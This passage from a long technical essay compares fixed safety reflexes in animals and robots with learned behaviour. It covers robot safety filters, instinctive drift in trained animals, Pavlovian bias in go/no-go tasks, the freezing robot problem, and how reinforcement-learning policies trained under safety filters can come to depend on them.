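The table compares the three fixed layers with System 0.

| System | Trigger | Response | Commands per second | Precedence | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper closing too fast on an obstacle | Smallest sufficient correction | 20 | Filter | 1,600 simulated episodes, video of a real arm |
| Guardrails on the X-62A | Shrinking margin to a limit | Blend with a level turn | Not given | Shifts towards the backup | 14 flight tests with a human pilot |
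| Halos (general design) | Plan fails a safety check | Fallback plan | Not given | Safety stack | Company description |
| Helix 02, System 0 | None, always active | Balance and movement | 1,000 | Follows targets from System 1 | Company demonstrations |

None of these accounts gives the layer's false-alarm rate or its intervention rate (how often it overrides the controller). Without these rates, readers can't tell whether a robot rarely crashes because its policy is good or because the layer keeps correcting a poor one.

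For cars, *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, explains how engineers could measure false alarms. One sample requirement is that a car brake needlessly at high speed no more than once in 10,000 hours. This figure is an illustrative target, not a measured result. Even at that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven at high speed for an hour a day, would have about ten such events daily.

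Engineers would need about 30,000 hours of driving without false braking to be 95% confident that a car meets the target. If false braking happens once every *N* hours on average, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*T*/*N*), which falls to 5% when *T* is about 3*N*.

Engineers don't have to repeat the test drives for each new version of the software. As Topan and colleagues point out, they can replay recorded sensor data to the braking system and count every unwarranted attempt to brake. Each attempt is itself a failure, so they don't need to simulate what the car would do next. Testing whether a car avoids collisions at junctions is harder because it requires a simulation in which other road users react to the car. A company with enough recordings of ordinary driving could therefore estimate its safety layer's false-alarm rate much more easily than the number of crashes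 the layer prevents.

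## What fixed responses cost in flexibility

A built-in response can work exactly as it evolved to and still work against the animal. Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for fairs, shops and television commercials, met this problem repeatedly. Their 1961 paper, *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, describes what went wrong after they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

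Keller and Marian Breland taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, rewarding them with food after every four or five. At first the pigs worked quickly. Over the following weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. A pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, too slow to earn enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help.

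A raccoon learned to put one coin in a box, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time. Raccoons rub food in the wild, which can strip the shell from a crayfish. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" to describe how a trained action gradually shifts towards the way the species naturally gets food, even if this delays the food or prevents the animal from getting it.

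The Brelands give few figures, so it is hard to say how common such failures were. In one display, chickens had to peck toy capsules off a slide. Most learned to do this, but about a fifth dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor.

### Pigeons and chicks that lose their food

Pigeons readily peck a light that predicts food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins in which a key lit up before each delivery of grain. The pigeons did not have to peck the key to get the grain, yet 68 of 70 pecked it within 160 trials.

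In 1969, Williams and Williams ran an experiment in which a pigeon's peck turned off a light and cancelled the food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a significant amount of food.

By contrast, *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006) reports that cancelling the food almost eliminated pecking in 12 pigeons, which averaged 1.3 pecks a minute. The light went out at the first peck in the 1969 procedure but stayed on for a fixed time in the later one, which may explain part of the difference. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds differed too. Their model reproduces the 1969 results with a strong Pavlovian influence and the later results with a weak one. They chose these settings by hand to fit the results, so the model shows only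 that individual differences could explain the conflict.

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put hungry chicks, a few days old, in a runway where they had to walk away from a food cup to reach it. The cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so a chick that walked 10 cm towards the cup ended up 10 cm further from it, and one that walked 10 cm away ended up 10 cm closer.

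Each chick had 100 trials. For some, the cup moved alone, and for others, everything they could see moved with it. For control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it.

| What moved | Success when chicks had to walk away | Success when chicks had to approach |
|---|---:|---:|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| Everything in view | 22% | 94% |

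When Hershberger switched the apparatus off, the chicks that had been failing reached the food in at least 97% of trials.

One chick did learn a way round the problem, although other researchers sometimes cite this experiment as evidence that chicks can't learn to walk away from food. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up, watching a piece of shiny tape above the cup, and looked down only when the tape was straight ahead. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it looked at the cup too early, it started chasing the cup like the other chicks.

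Hershberger argues that an animal approaches something by moving so that it appears larger, and that the apparatus reversed the effect of each correction. He attributes the chase to how a chick carries out an approach, whatever it expects to gain, rather than to a Pavlovian response. Under either explanation, a fixed link between seeing food and moving towards it kept most of the chicks from eating.

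These cases all involve approach, but defences can fail in the same way. The moving cup struck another of Hershberger's chicks several times, and the chick became afraid of it. The chick's attempts to get away moved the cup too, and the chick ran to the end of the runway as many as seven times in one trial. Similarly, Bolles's rats froze when they needed to press a lever.

### When people have to act under threat

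In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) tested approach and avoidance in one experiment. The 47 participants saw each of four abstract pictures 60 times. After each picture, they could press a button or do nothing. Two pictures offered a chance to win £1, and the other two carried a risk of losing £1. Within each pair, pressing was right for one picture and holding back was right for the other. The right choice brought the better outcome 80% of the time and the wrong choice 20% of the time.

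People were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss. They were also better at holding back to avoid a loss than at holding back to win. de Berker, Tirole and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act*, found the same pattern in 60 people doing a similar task, and give the accuracy in each condition:

| Correct action | To win | To avoid a loss |
|---|---:|---:|
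| Press | 87.6% | 77.0% |
| Hold back | 58.3% | 77.8% |

People were 29 percentage points better at pressing than at holding back when they could win, but no better when they could lose. People generally prefer to press, so the effect of a threat that favours holding back appears here as the loss of that advantage. Half of these volunteers had put a hand in cold water beforehand to induce stress, which made them somewhat worse at learning to press, so the upper row would probably be a little higher without it.

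The model that best fitted the choices in the first experiment adds two terms to the learned value of pressing:

score for pressing = *Q*(press) + *b* + π*V*

Here *b* is the general preference for pressing, *V* is the average outcome the person has learned to expect from the picture, and π sets the strength of the Pavlovian influence. The score for holding back is just its learned value.

A person who always holds back correctly wins £1 80% of the time, so *V* rises to 0.8 (counting £1 as 1). This strengthens the urge to press, which makes holding back harder. When the threat is a loss, as with the jellyfish, success instead weakens the urge to hold back. This could be one reason why holding back to win is the hardest condition.

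Only 26 of the 47 people learned all four pictures by Guitart-Masip and colleagues' standard, which included getting at least 80% correct for every picture in the second half. The bias doesn't depend on money. *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* describes a version of the task that uses electric shocks as the punishment.

Practice does little to remove Pavlovian bias. Ereira and colleagues trained five groups for three days on different versions of the task, and the bias shrank in only one group (described in Vahedi, Mundorf and colleagues, 2024, *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning*). Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024), in *Pavlovian impatience*, say the bias is rigid because Pavlovian control learns from cues alone. Evidence that an action fails therefore doesn't directly correct a Pavlovian response.

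### Good options the agent never tries

A wrong response hurts the agent's performance each time it occurs. A fixed response can also keep the agent from discovering a better option, and this harm can last much longer.

In the go/no-go task, pressing for a picture that rewards holding back still wins 20% of the time. Guitart-Masip and colleagues point out that someone who happens to win this way may keep pressing and never try holding back. Two of their participants held back so rarely on these pictures that the researchers could not use their values for holding back in the brain-imaging analysis. Both got more than 80% right in the other three conditions, so they had understood the task.

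Engineers can create the same problem with a rule that blocks actions. Standard proofs that a reinforcement learner will find the best policy assume that it has some chance of trying every action in every state. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives an example of a rule that breaks this condition. An agent in a four-by-four grid may go right only after two consecutive moves up, so it can never go right from the bottom two rows. If the best route goes right along the bottom, the agent won't learn its value.

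A different rule forbids two moves to the right in a row. The agent can still go right from any given square if it entered that square from below, so it can still learn the value of every action. Chen proposes designing restrictions this way, so that what the agent may do depends on how it arrived. The method for checking that a restriction preserves the best policy requires a known environment in which actions have predictable results.

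This approach suits a restriction such as avoiding repeated right turns to protect a robot's faulty motor, but not a cliff edge, where stepping off is just as bad from any direction. As long as the rule blocks only fatal steps, the agent loses nothing by never learning exactly how bad the fall would be.

### False alarms and frozen robots

If false alarms are rare, the time an agent loses to them is the number of alarms multiplied by the length of each interruption. Frequent false alarms can stop the agent almost completely.

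Suppose a robot stops whenever someone passes close by, and starts again after five seconds without another alarm. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate λ and the waiting time is τ, the share of time the robot spends moving is:

*e*^(−λτ)

The robot moves 92% of the time with one alarm a minute, 37% with 12 a minute, and 5% with 36. The wait triggered by each alarm is no longer or less reasonable at higher rates, but each new alarm restarts it.

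Robots that plan a path through a crowd can get stuck for a related reason. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, a planner that predicts each person's movements separately will classify every path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours.

Predicting each person's path more accurately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose four people, each 0.5 m wide, are walking abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide. If they are evenly spaced, they leave five gaps of 0.2 m. A robot 0.6 m wide can't fit through any of them, even if it knows exactly where each person is heading. The gaps add up to 1 m, so the robot could get through if the people moved closer together, as people usually do. Trautman and Krause therefore had the planner predict how everyone, including the robot, would make room for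 each other.

Trautman and colleagues later tested this approach in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. Caution based on a poor model of people was therefore both slower and less safe. But someone looking at a phone may not make room, so a robot that plans on cooperation still needs a rule for stopping when people don't cooperate.

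An overly cautious safe set lowers the best return a policy can achieve, and more training can't recover the loss. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps through a narrow but safe passage, or in 20 steps by going around. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95, the short route returns 0.95⁹, or 0.63, and the long one 0.95¹⁹, or 0.38. If the filter leaves too large a margin around the walls and closes the passage, the best available return falls by 40%. The braking filter that allowed for several errors at once, and therefore had to intervene at 2.9 m instead of 1.2 m, could close passages like this.

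### A filter with no long-run cost

Despite these examples, safety need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a filter is permissive enough, the best policy trained and run through it gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never enters a failure state.

The theorem uses the largest possible safe set, which contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter has to meet two conditions in this set:

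- It replaces any action that could take the agent out of the set with one that can't.
- It leaves every other action unchanged.

Under these conditions, any policy running through the filter stays in the safe set, so its behaviour is safe. A policy that is already safe chooses only actions that the filter does not change, so it behaves the same with or without the filter. The filter therefore allows all safe behaviours and no others, and the best behaviour it allows is that of the best safe policy.

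The learner doesn't need to know about the filter, which it can treat as part of its environment. It must receive the reward for the action that the filter actually carries out. The theorem also has these premises:

- Training starts inside the safe set, and that set isn't empty.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning method would find the best policy in an ordinary environment of this kind.
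- The same filter stays on after training.

The result is compatible with Chen's because Chen compares a restricted learner with the best policy of any kind, while Oh and colleagues compare it with the best safe policy. Their standard of safety is also absolute, so it excludes a route with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, however much time the route would save.

They tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting a wall or any of four pillars. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They used two filters, both with a backup policy trained beforehand. One checked each proposed action by simulating the backup policy, as some Simplex filters do, and the other used a neural network to estimate whether the action was safe.

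The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs of each task. The network made some mistakes but had fewer violations than either of two methods without a filter. Policies trained with the filters finished with rewards at least as high as those of the other methods. On the circle task, the simulating filter also made learning much faster, probably because fast driving near the wall would otherwise have caused many crashes.

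The theorem doesn't cover that extra speed, because it concerns only the eventual result. The experiments also used approximations of a perfect filter, so they suggest that small departures from the premises can be harmless. But a car that can always stop safely is an easy case. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, and a robot that stands still in a doorway can endanger people behind it.

### Which premises real reflexes fail

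Animal defences can fail both conditions for a perfect filter. They often act when there is no danger. At the threshold in Nesse's example, 99 alarms in 100 are false, so the response replaces many safe actions. It can also replace a safe action with a harmful one, as when people pulled back from a jellyfish they should have touched.

A Pavlovian response also changes as the animal learns new triggers, and its threshold can shift with hunger or surroundings, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed filter. Where the response works as a weighted bias, it doesn't guarantee safety either, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. In Mahajan and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent with the strongest bias was slow and also suffered more pain.

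A coarse engineered layer can let an unsafe action through, as when a bumper doesn't register a sideways collision. It can also change a safe action, as when a barrier-based filter brakes well before it needs to. AEGIS, the filter for robot arms, lowered success on long tasks, but the policy had been trained without it. The theorem doesn't apply to that result because it covers a policy trained with its filter.

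In a crowd, even a perfect filter might freeze a robot. If the designer assumes that people may move in any way, the safe set may be empty, meaning that there is no state from which the robot can be certain of avoiding a collision. Assuming that people will behave reasonably makes the set larger but the guarantee weaker. The theorem rules out a loss from filtering only after someone has chosen a model of how people move, and a poor choice can bring that loss back. People may also change how they walk once they know how the robot reacts, which breaks the assumption of an unchanging environment.

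### When rigidity is worth its price

A simple comparison shows when a fixed response is the better bargain. Suppose an agent meets a certain cue *N* times in its life. The fixed response is wrong in a fraction *q* of these encounters, and each mistake costs *C*. A learner instead suffers harm *H* in each of *m* encounters, after which it always responds correctly. The fixed response costs less in total when:

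*NqC* < *mH*

Suppose an agent has 1,000 encounters, and a fixed response is wrong in 5% of them, losing 1 point each time. If a learning agent needs seven harmful encounters to learn the right response, the fixed response loses fewer points overall when each harmful encounter loses more than about 7 points. If conditions change and the fixed response is wrong half the time, that threshold rises to about 71 points. It rises by the same amount if the error rate stays at 5% but the agent has ten times as many encounters, because the learner still needs only seven harmful encounters to learn.

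A fixed response has the greatest advantage over learning when harm is irreversible, because an agent killed by its first mistake can't learn from it. Fixed responses also suit rare dangers. An agent that meets a danger only two or three times in its life has little chance to learn about it, and a wrong fixed response would have few chances to harm it. The danger must also keep the same form, or the response that suited earlier generations or an earlier design will be wrong too often.

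Withdrawal from a hot surface meets these conditions. Burns can do permanent damage, heat is dangerous in the same way everywhere, and the first touch leaves no time for trial and error. The go/no-go task meets none of them. A wrong choice costs at most £1, the right response depends on an arbitrary picture, and people have 60 chances to learn the response for each picture.

For a delivery robot in a crowd, the risk of irreversible harm from hitting someone favours a fixed response, but the safest movement depends on what the people nearby are about to do, which favours a learned one. A fixed rule to stop when someone is very close may be worth the lost flexibility, but a fixed rule to keep several metres from everyone would leave the robot standing still for much of the day.

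## What a policy learns while an override is correcting it

A policy that trains under a safety filter learns partly from actions it did not choose. Suppose the braking robot from earlier is moving at 2 m/s with an obstacle 2 m ahead. Its policy proposes holding a steady speed (an acceleration of 0), but a barrier-based filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead, and the robot stays safe and later earns a reward. A reinforcement learner improves its policy using records of actions and their results, so the engineer has to decide whether to record the 0 the policy proposed or the −1 the robot carried out.

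This is a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which choices deserve credit or blame for a result. The engineer's decision affects how well the policy works with the filter and what it would do without the filter.

### Which action to record

Hamilton and colleagues set out the main options. The simplest is to record the policy's proposed action along with the result of the correction. The learner then treats the filter as part of the world and learns that proposing a steady speed near an obstacle turns out well, which is true as long as the filter works.

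The engineer can keep the same record but subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. The proposal then lowers the robot's total reward even though the robot came to no harm.

Another option is to record the action the robot carried out. The policy then learns that braking works in this situation, but the record leaves out the action the policy proposed, so nothing in it directly makes the policy less likely to propose that action again.

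Recording the executed action also suits only some learning methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method, makes actions more or less likely according to how they turned out, and its calculation assumes that the policy itself chose them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore say that on-policy methods must store the action the policy proposed. An off-policy method such as soft actor-critic (SAC) can learn from another controller's actions, so it can treat the filter as an expert.

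Hamilton and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum while a filter corrected their actions. The maximum return was 1,000. When the training data recorded the executed action instead of the one the policy chose, PPO agents averaged 851 with the filter on and 307 with it off, while SAC agents averaged about 985 either way. In a spacecraft docking task, PPO agents trained this way never docked, and the filter intervened at almost every step.

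A more elaborate method stores two records for each override, one with the corrected action and its actual result, and one with the policy's proposed action and an estimate of its result. Hamilton and colleagues left this method for future work.

### Why bad proposals can look equally good

If the robot's policy had proposed an acceleration of 1 or 2 m/s² instead of 0, the filter would still have braked at 1 m/s², and the robot would have ended up in the same state with the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The learner's value estimate becomes flat across the unsafe actions, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the proposal.

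A penalty can restore this information, depending on its form. The table compares a constant penalty of 0.1 with one equal to 0.1 times the square of the correction.

| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Executed acceleration (m/s²) | Constant penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A learner that moves its proposal from 2 to 1 gains nothing under the constant penalty. Under the scaled penalty, it gains 0.5 and keeps gaining with further moves in that direction until its proposal is safe.

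Action aliasing can hurt performance even while the filter is on. If the best action for the robot were to brake at 1.5 m/s², a policy stuck proposing 0 would keep braking at 1 and never try 1.5. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor drone. After 50 updates, the policy was still proposing an unsafe action, and the filter's correction was not the best safe action. A policy that tries actions at random has a better chance of escaping, because some of its proposals will be safe.

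An engineer can instead build the filter into the policy as its last step, so that training accounts for how the filter changes each proposal. The problem remains, because moving the proposal from 2 to 1 leaves the output at −1, so the effect calculated in training is still zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable value. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with a suitable penalty added to training, this arrangement performed as well as the other or better in a range of tasks.

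### Agents that need their filter

A policy depends on an override if it is safe or successful only while the override is active. This dependence can arise from aliasing. Without a penalty, proposals of 0 and 2 earn the robot the same reward throughout training, and the difference between them appears only when someone turns off the filter.

Hamilton and colleagues measured dependence on the filter by training 880 agents, with 10 random seeds for each setup, and testing each finished agent 100 times with the filter on and off. They used PPO and SAC. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m.

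The table gives the success rates for PPO agents whose filter simulated a backup controller to decide when to intervene.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In 2D docking, the penalty reduced the drop in performance without the filter by 31 percentage points, from 58 to 27. However, 19 of those points came from agents doing worse with the filter on, and only 12 came from agents doing better with it off. In 3D docking, agents trained with a penalty showed no drop. The pendulum agents succeeded every time, with or without the filter, even if they had trained without a penalty.

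Agents trained in the same way varied in their dependence on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines which agents develop it. A penalty made dependence less likely, but they did not test how the size of the penalty affects this.

A policy can depend on an override even if its success rate barely changes without it. In 2D docking with a filter that used a precomputed safe set, PPO agents trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But the filter intervened in 242 steps of an average attempt, and with it off the agents broke a speed limit in 155 of 230 steps. They had learned to dock but relied on the filter to enforce the speed limit. Agents trained with a penalty needed only about one intervention per attempt and succeeded slightly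 more often.

The same caution applies to the finding that SAC agents became dependent less often. With this filter, they almost never completed the 2D docking task, so their success rate had little room to fall. When they had trained without a penalty, removing the filter still lowered their average return from −15 to −55. Hamilton and colleagues note that the rewards were designed with PPO in mind.

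The most effective setup overall used no filter during training and penalised the agent for breaking the safety rules. Such an agent can't become dependent on a filter it has never had, but it has to break the rules to learn them, which is acceptable only in simulation.

### How large the penalty has to be

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied penalty size using a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The path extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the drone could not follow it exactly. They trained PPO policies with a filter and subtracted the squared size of each correction, weighted by α, from the reward. The maximum return was 250.

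| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the highest return with the filter on, but the policy lost 85% of that return without it. Raising the weight to 10 reduced the filtered return by less than 2%, and turning the filter off then caused no loss on average. At 100, the policy was more cautious and did worse. In this task, a moderate penalty made the policy much less dependent on the filter while barely reducing its return, but the best weight will differ where rewards and corrections have different typical sizes.

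Even at a weight of 10, removing the filter was not safe. The unfiltered return varied more between runs and starting points, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14. Policies at every weight also exceeded the permitted limits when the filter was off, though less often at higher weights. The return measured only how closely the drone followed its path, so it did not fall when the drone followed the path out of bounds.

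The first row of the table shows the opposite mismatch, where a filter was added to a policy trained without one. The policy's return fell by a tenth because it kept outputting actions that the filter had to correct, and the drone's controls became jerkier. A policy adapts to the system it trains in, so adding a filter afterwards can cause problems as well as removing one.

In tests on a real drone, training with the filter and a weight of 1 raised the return from 264 to 316 out of 375. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for leaving the limits reached 312, so most of this gain did not require a filter during training. The filter's clearer benefit was keeping the drone within its limits during training. In the simulated task, the drone was outside them in 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for the policy in the first row.

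### Training through the filter

Robots can do much worse against an opponent when their policy and filter fit together poorly. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots raced for each other's touchdown line on a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies trained with a filter won 76.5% of their games.

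Wu and colleagues also added the same filter to policies that had trained without it. This raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22 percentage points. Win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points, and the best of these policies won 53.5% of its games. The policies kept triggering the filter, which interrupted their play. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut the win rate of the strongest rival method from 68% to 46%.

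The policies trained with the filter also learned feints and sudden turns earlier. Wu and colleagues suggest that the filter steadied the robot whenever it approached danger, so the policy could focus on exploring tactics. A real robot trained this way reached the touchdown line in seven of ten attempts against a human defender and stopped a human attacker in seven of ten.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy through a filter with no penalty for interventions. The filter is a neural network that estimates the worst harm an action could lead to and changes the action as little as it can to avoid that harm. To isolate the effect of training through the filter, they compared FAITH with a version whose policy did not adapt to the filter during training. Both used a filter in the final tests.

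| Task | Return, trained through filter | Return, not trained through filter | Safe episodes, trained through filter | Safe episodes, not trained through filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car driving (Car-Circle) | 19.20 | 8.96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Moving a point along a line | −220.64 | −230.45 | 100% | 97.5% |

In the car task, training through the filter more than doubled the return. In the other task, it removed almost nine tenths of the shortfall relative to a mathematically optimal controller, which scored −219.37.

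FAITH's filter learns during training too, so it isn't strictly a fixed layer. But when Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it, the policy did nearly as well, with returns of 18.46 and −221.09. The benefit therefore doesn't require the filter to adapt to the policy.

The method also worked on a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. The humanoid stayed out of those areas in 99.95% of trials, compared with 80.4% under an ordinary policy without a filter, and earned 97% of that policy's return.

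None of these comparisons turns off the filter for a policy trained with it on, so they don't measure how much FAITH's policy depends on the filter. There is reason to expect some dependence, because in the moving-point task the highest rewards lie outside the safe zone and the policy isn't penalized for proposing to go there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no formal guarantee because the learned filter can make errors.

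Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, used an override to train policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save computing and communication but leave the machine uncorrected for longer. The agent lost 100 points for each override. Policies trained without the override and its penalty settled on shorter waits:

| Machine | Average wait with override | Average wait without override |
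|---|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

This experiment compared separately trained policies, so it shows that the override and its penalty helped training. It doesn't show how a finished policy would behave if its override were removed. With the pole, the override was active only 0.04% of the time after training, which suggests that the policy rarely relied on it in familiar conditions.

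Haroon and colleagues could not get PPO to work well with their override, but SAC worked well. Hamilton and colleagues had found that PPO benefited more from a filter. The two groups used different tasks, rewards and penalties, so their results give little basis for a general rule about which method to pair with an override.

### Resuming control after an override

A policy with a memory can also have trouble once the override ends. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated drone crossing a 20-metre square among ten other aircraft. The drone could detect at most three of them at a time, and it had no information about its destination for 40 of every 45 steps. Its policy was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. A policy without memory reached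 its destination only about 10% of the time, even with only three other aircraft.

During an override, a supervisor steers the drone while the network keeps updating its memory from a flight it isn't controlling. Conrad and colleagues used five supervisors:

- The handcrafted supervisor followed simple rules for avoiding collisions and heading to the destination, using the same information as the policy.
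- The oracular supervisor had the true positions of all aircraft and chose a safe heading towards the destination.
- The max-separation supervisor turned away from the nearest aircraft and ignored the destination.
- The antagonistic supervisor steered away from the destination and towards the nearest aircraft, stopping just short of a collision.
- The hold-heading supervisor flew straight on, as a drone might after losing its radio link.

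The policies trained with only the first four overrides, so they first encountered hold-heading in the tests. By the later stages of training, half the flights included an override lasting 0.5 to 2 seconds. Conrad and colleagues masked the policy's proposals during an override, so it got neither credit nor blame for them. The part of the system that estimates future reward still learned from those steps. Because these overrides came at random times, the policy had little opportunity to learn to rely on them in an emergency.

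Conrad and colleagues measured the harm by running each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. They left out pairs with a collision during the override or in the 1.5 seconds after it, since the supervisor might have caused the collision. With an ordinary recurrent policy, the override led to a later collision in 15% of pairs and turned a successful flight into a failure in 23%.

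Part of the harm came from the drone being in a different place, and part came from its memory. Putting the memory from an interrupted flight into a drone on its original, uninterrupted course raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Clearing the memory when the override ended made matters worse, because it also removed useful information. One long override did more harm than several short ones. In one test, a single 20-step override ruined 48% of otherwise successful flights, while four 5-step overrides ruined about 30%.

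Conrad and colleagues then built three networks that also receive the policy's last proposal and a signal showing whether a supervisor replaced it. The networks differ in how they combine this information with their memory of the flight. All three reduced later collisions to between 4% and 6% of pairs and lost successes to between 7% and 14%. The largest reductions were 74% for collisions and 69% for lost successes. The ordinary policy had also trained with overrides, so training with them was not enough by itself to achieve this.

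The new networks also helped when a human operator took over, reducing the share of successes lost from about 65% to between 21% and 25%, though this test involved only one operator and 40 flights per network. When the override responded reliably to nearby aircraft, two of the networks still helped, but the one that kept a separate memory for overrides did little better than the ordinary policy.

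### When dependence matters

If the filter is always present and correct, the policy's dependence on it does no harm. The machine's behaviour comes from the policy and filter together, so what the policy would do alone is irrelevant. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take this view, since they assume that the filter stays on after training. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance under this condition. Training the policy to be independent of the filter can also reduce performance, as it did for the 2D docking agents and the drone with the heaviest penalty.

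Real filters do not fully meet this condition. In the touchdown games, robots trained and tested with the filter still broke a safety rule in 10% of games. On the Create 3, a single setting turns off the reflexes. When the filter fails or is turned off, a policy that has learned to rely on it to avoid danger has no other protection.

Dependence also makes small faults in the filter more serious, because a dependent policy triggers it more often. Suppose a filter fails at random in one of every 10,000 interventions. The docking agents that needed 242 interventions per attempt would experience a failure in about 2.4% of attempts, compared with about 0.01% for those trained with a penalty, which needed about one intervention per attempt.

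A policy that rarely needs its override in training may need it often when conditions change. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart and pole 30% lighter, the override, which had almost never acted before, was active 13.9% of the time. It kept the pole stable, and the policy shortened its waits. Training the policy on a range of masses removed this sensitivity to mass. A change in the machine can also make the override's model wrong, so the override may be least reliable when the policy needs it most.

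A moderate penalty is therefore well justified when the filter might fail, even if the engineer never intends to remove it. However, the penalty trains the agent to avoid interventions as well as danger, and the two do not always coincide. An engineer can check the result by turning off the filter in simulation and counting both safety violations and successes. Testing with a faulty filter, such as one that overestimates distances by 0.3 m, is also useful because a policy that copes without a filter in easy conditions may still crash when a faulty one corrects it too late.

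## How animals learn to forestall or suppress their reflexes

A reflex to pain can only limit the damage, because the pain has to come first. Porr and Wörgötter write in *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* that reflexes always occur "too late". An animal can learn to act on an earlier sign of danger and so avoid triggering the reflex. If the reflex responds to something harmless, or gets in the way of a better action, the animal can learn to suppress it.

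### Training an earlier response

*Isotropic Sequence Order Learning* (Porr and Wörgötter, 2003) gives the example of a hot surface. The skin feels heat radiating from the surface shortly before contact causes pain, so the warmth can serve as a warning. Porr and Wörgötter designed a learning rule that needs only these two signals and their order.

In the model, a single output, *v*, controls the movement. Each sensor's signal passes through a filter that stretches a brief pulse into a trace, which rises and then dies away in a damped oscillation. The trace of the warmth is therefore still present when the pain begins. With one early signal, the output is:

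*v* = ρ₀*u*₀ + ρ₁*u*₁

Here *u*₀ is the trace of the pain, *u*₁ is the trace of the warmth, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are their weights. At first ρ₀ is 1 and ρ₁ is 0, so only pain moves the hand. The weight of the warmth then changes at this rate, where μ is a small learning rate:

dρ₁/d*t* = μ*u*₁ × d*v*/d*t*

The weight grows if the output rises while the trace of the warmth is positive, as happens when pain follows soon after warmth.

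Porr and Wörgötter tested the rule on a robot with a built-in reflex to back away after a collision. Its range finders detected obstacles earlier, but at first their signals had no effect on its movement. To see how learning proceeds, suppose that each collision adds 0.2 to the weight of the range-finder signal, and that the robot needs a weight of 0.5 to turn away in time. (These numbers are invented.)

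1. On its first approach to a wall, the robot drives straight into it and the reflex backs it away. The output jumps while the range-finder trace is still active, so the weight rises to 0.2.
2. On the second approach, the robot turns slightly when it detects the wall, but still hits it. The weight rises to 0.4.
3. On the third approach, it turns more sharply but not enough, and the weight rises to 0.6.
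4. On the fourth approach, it turns away before touching the wall, and the reflex never fires.

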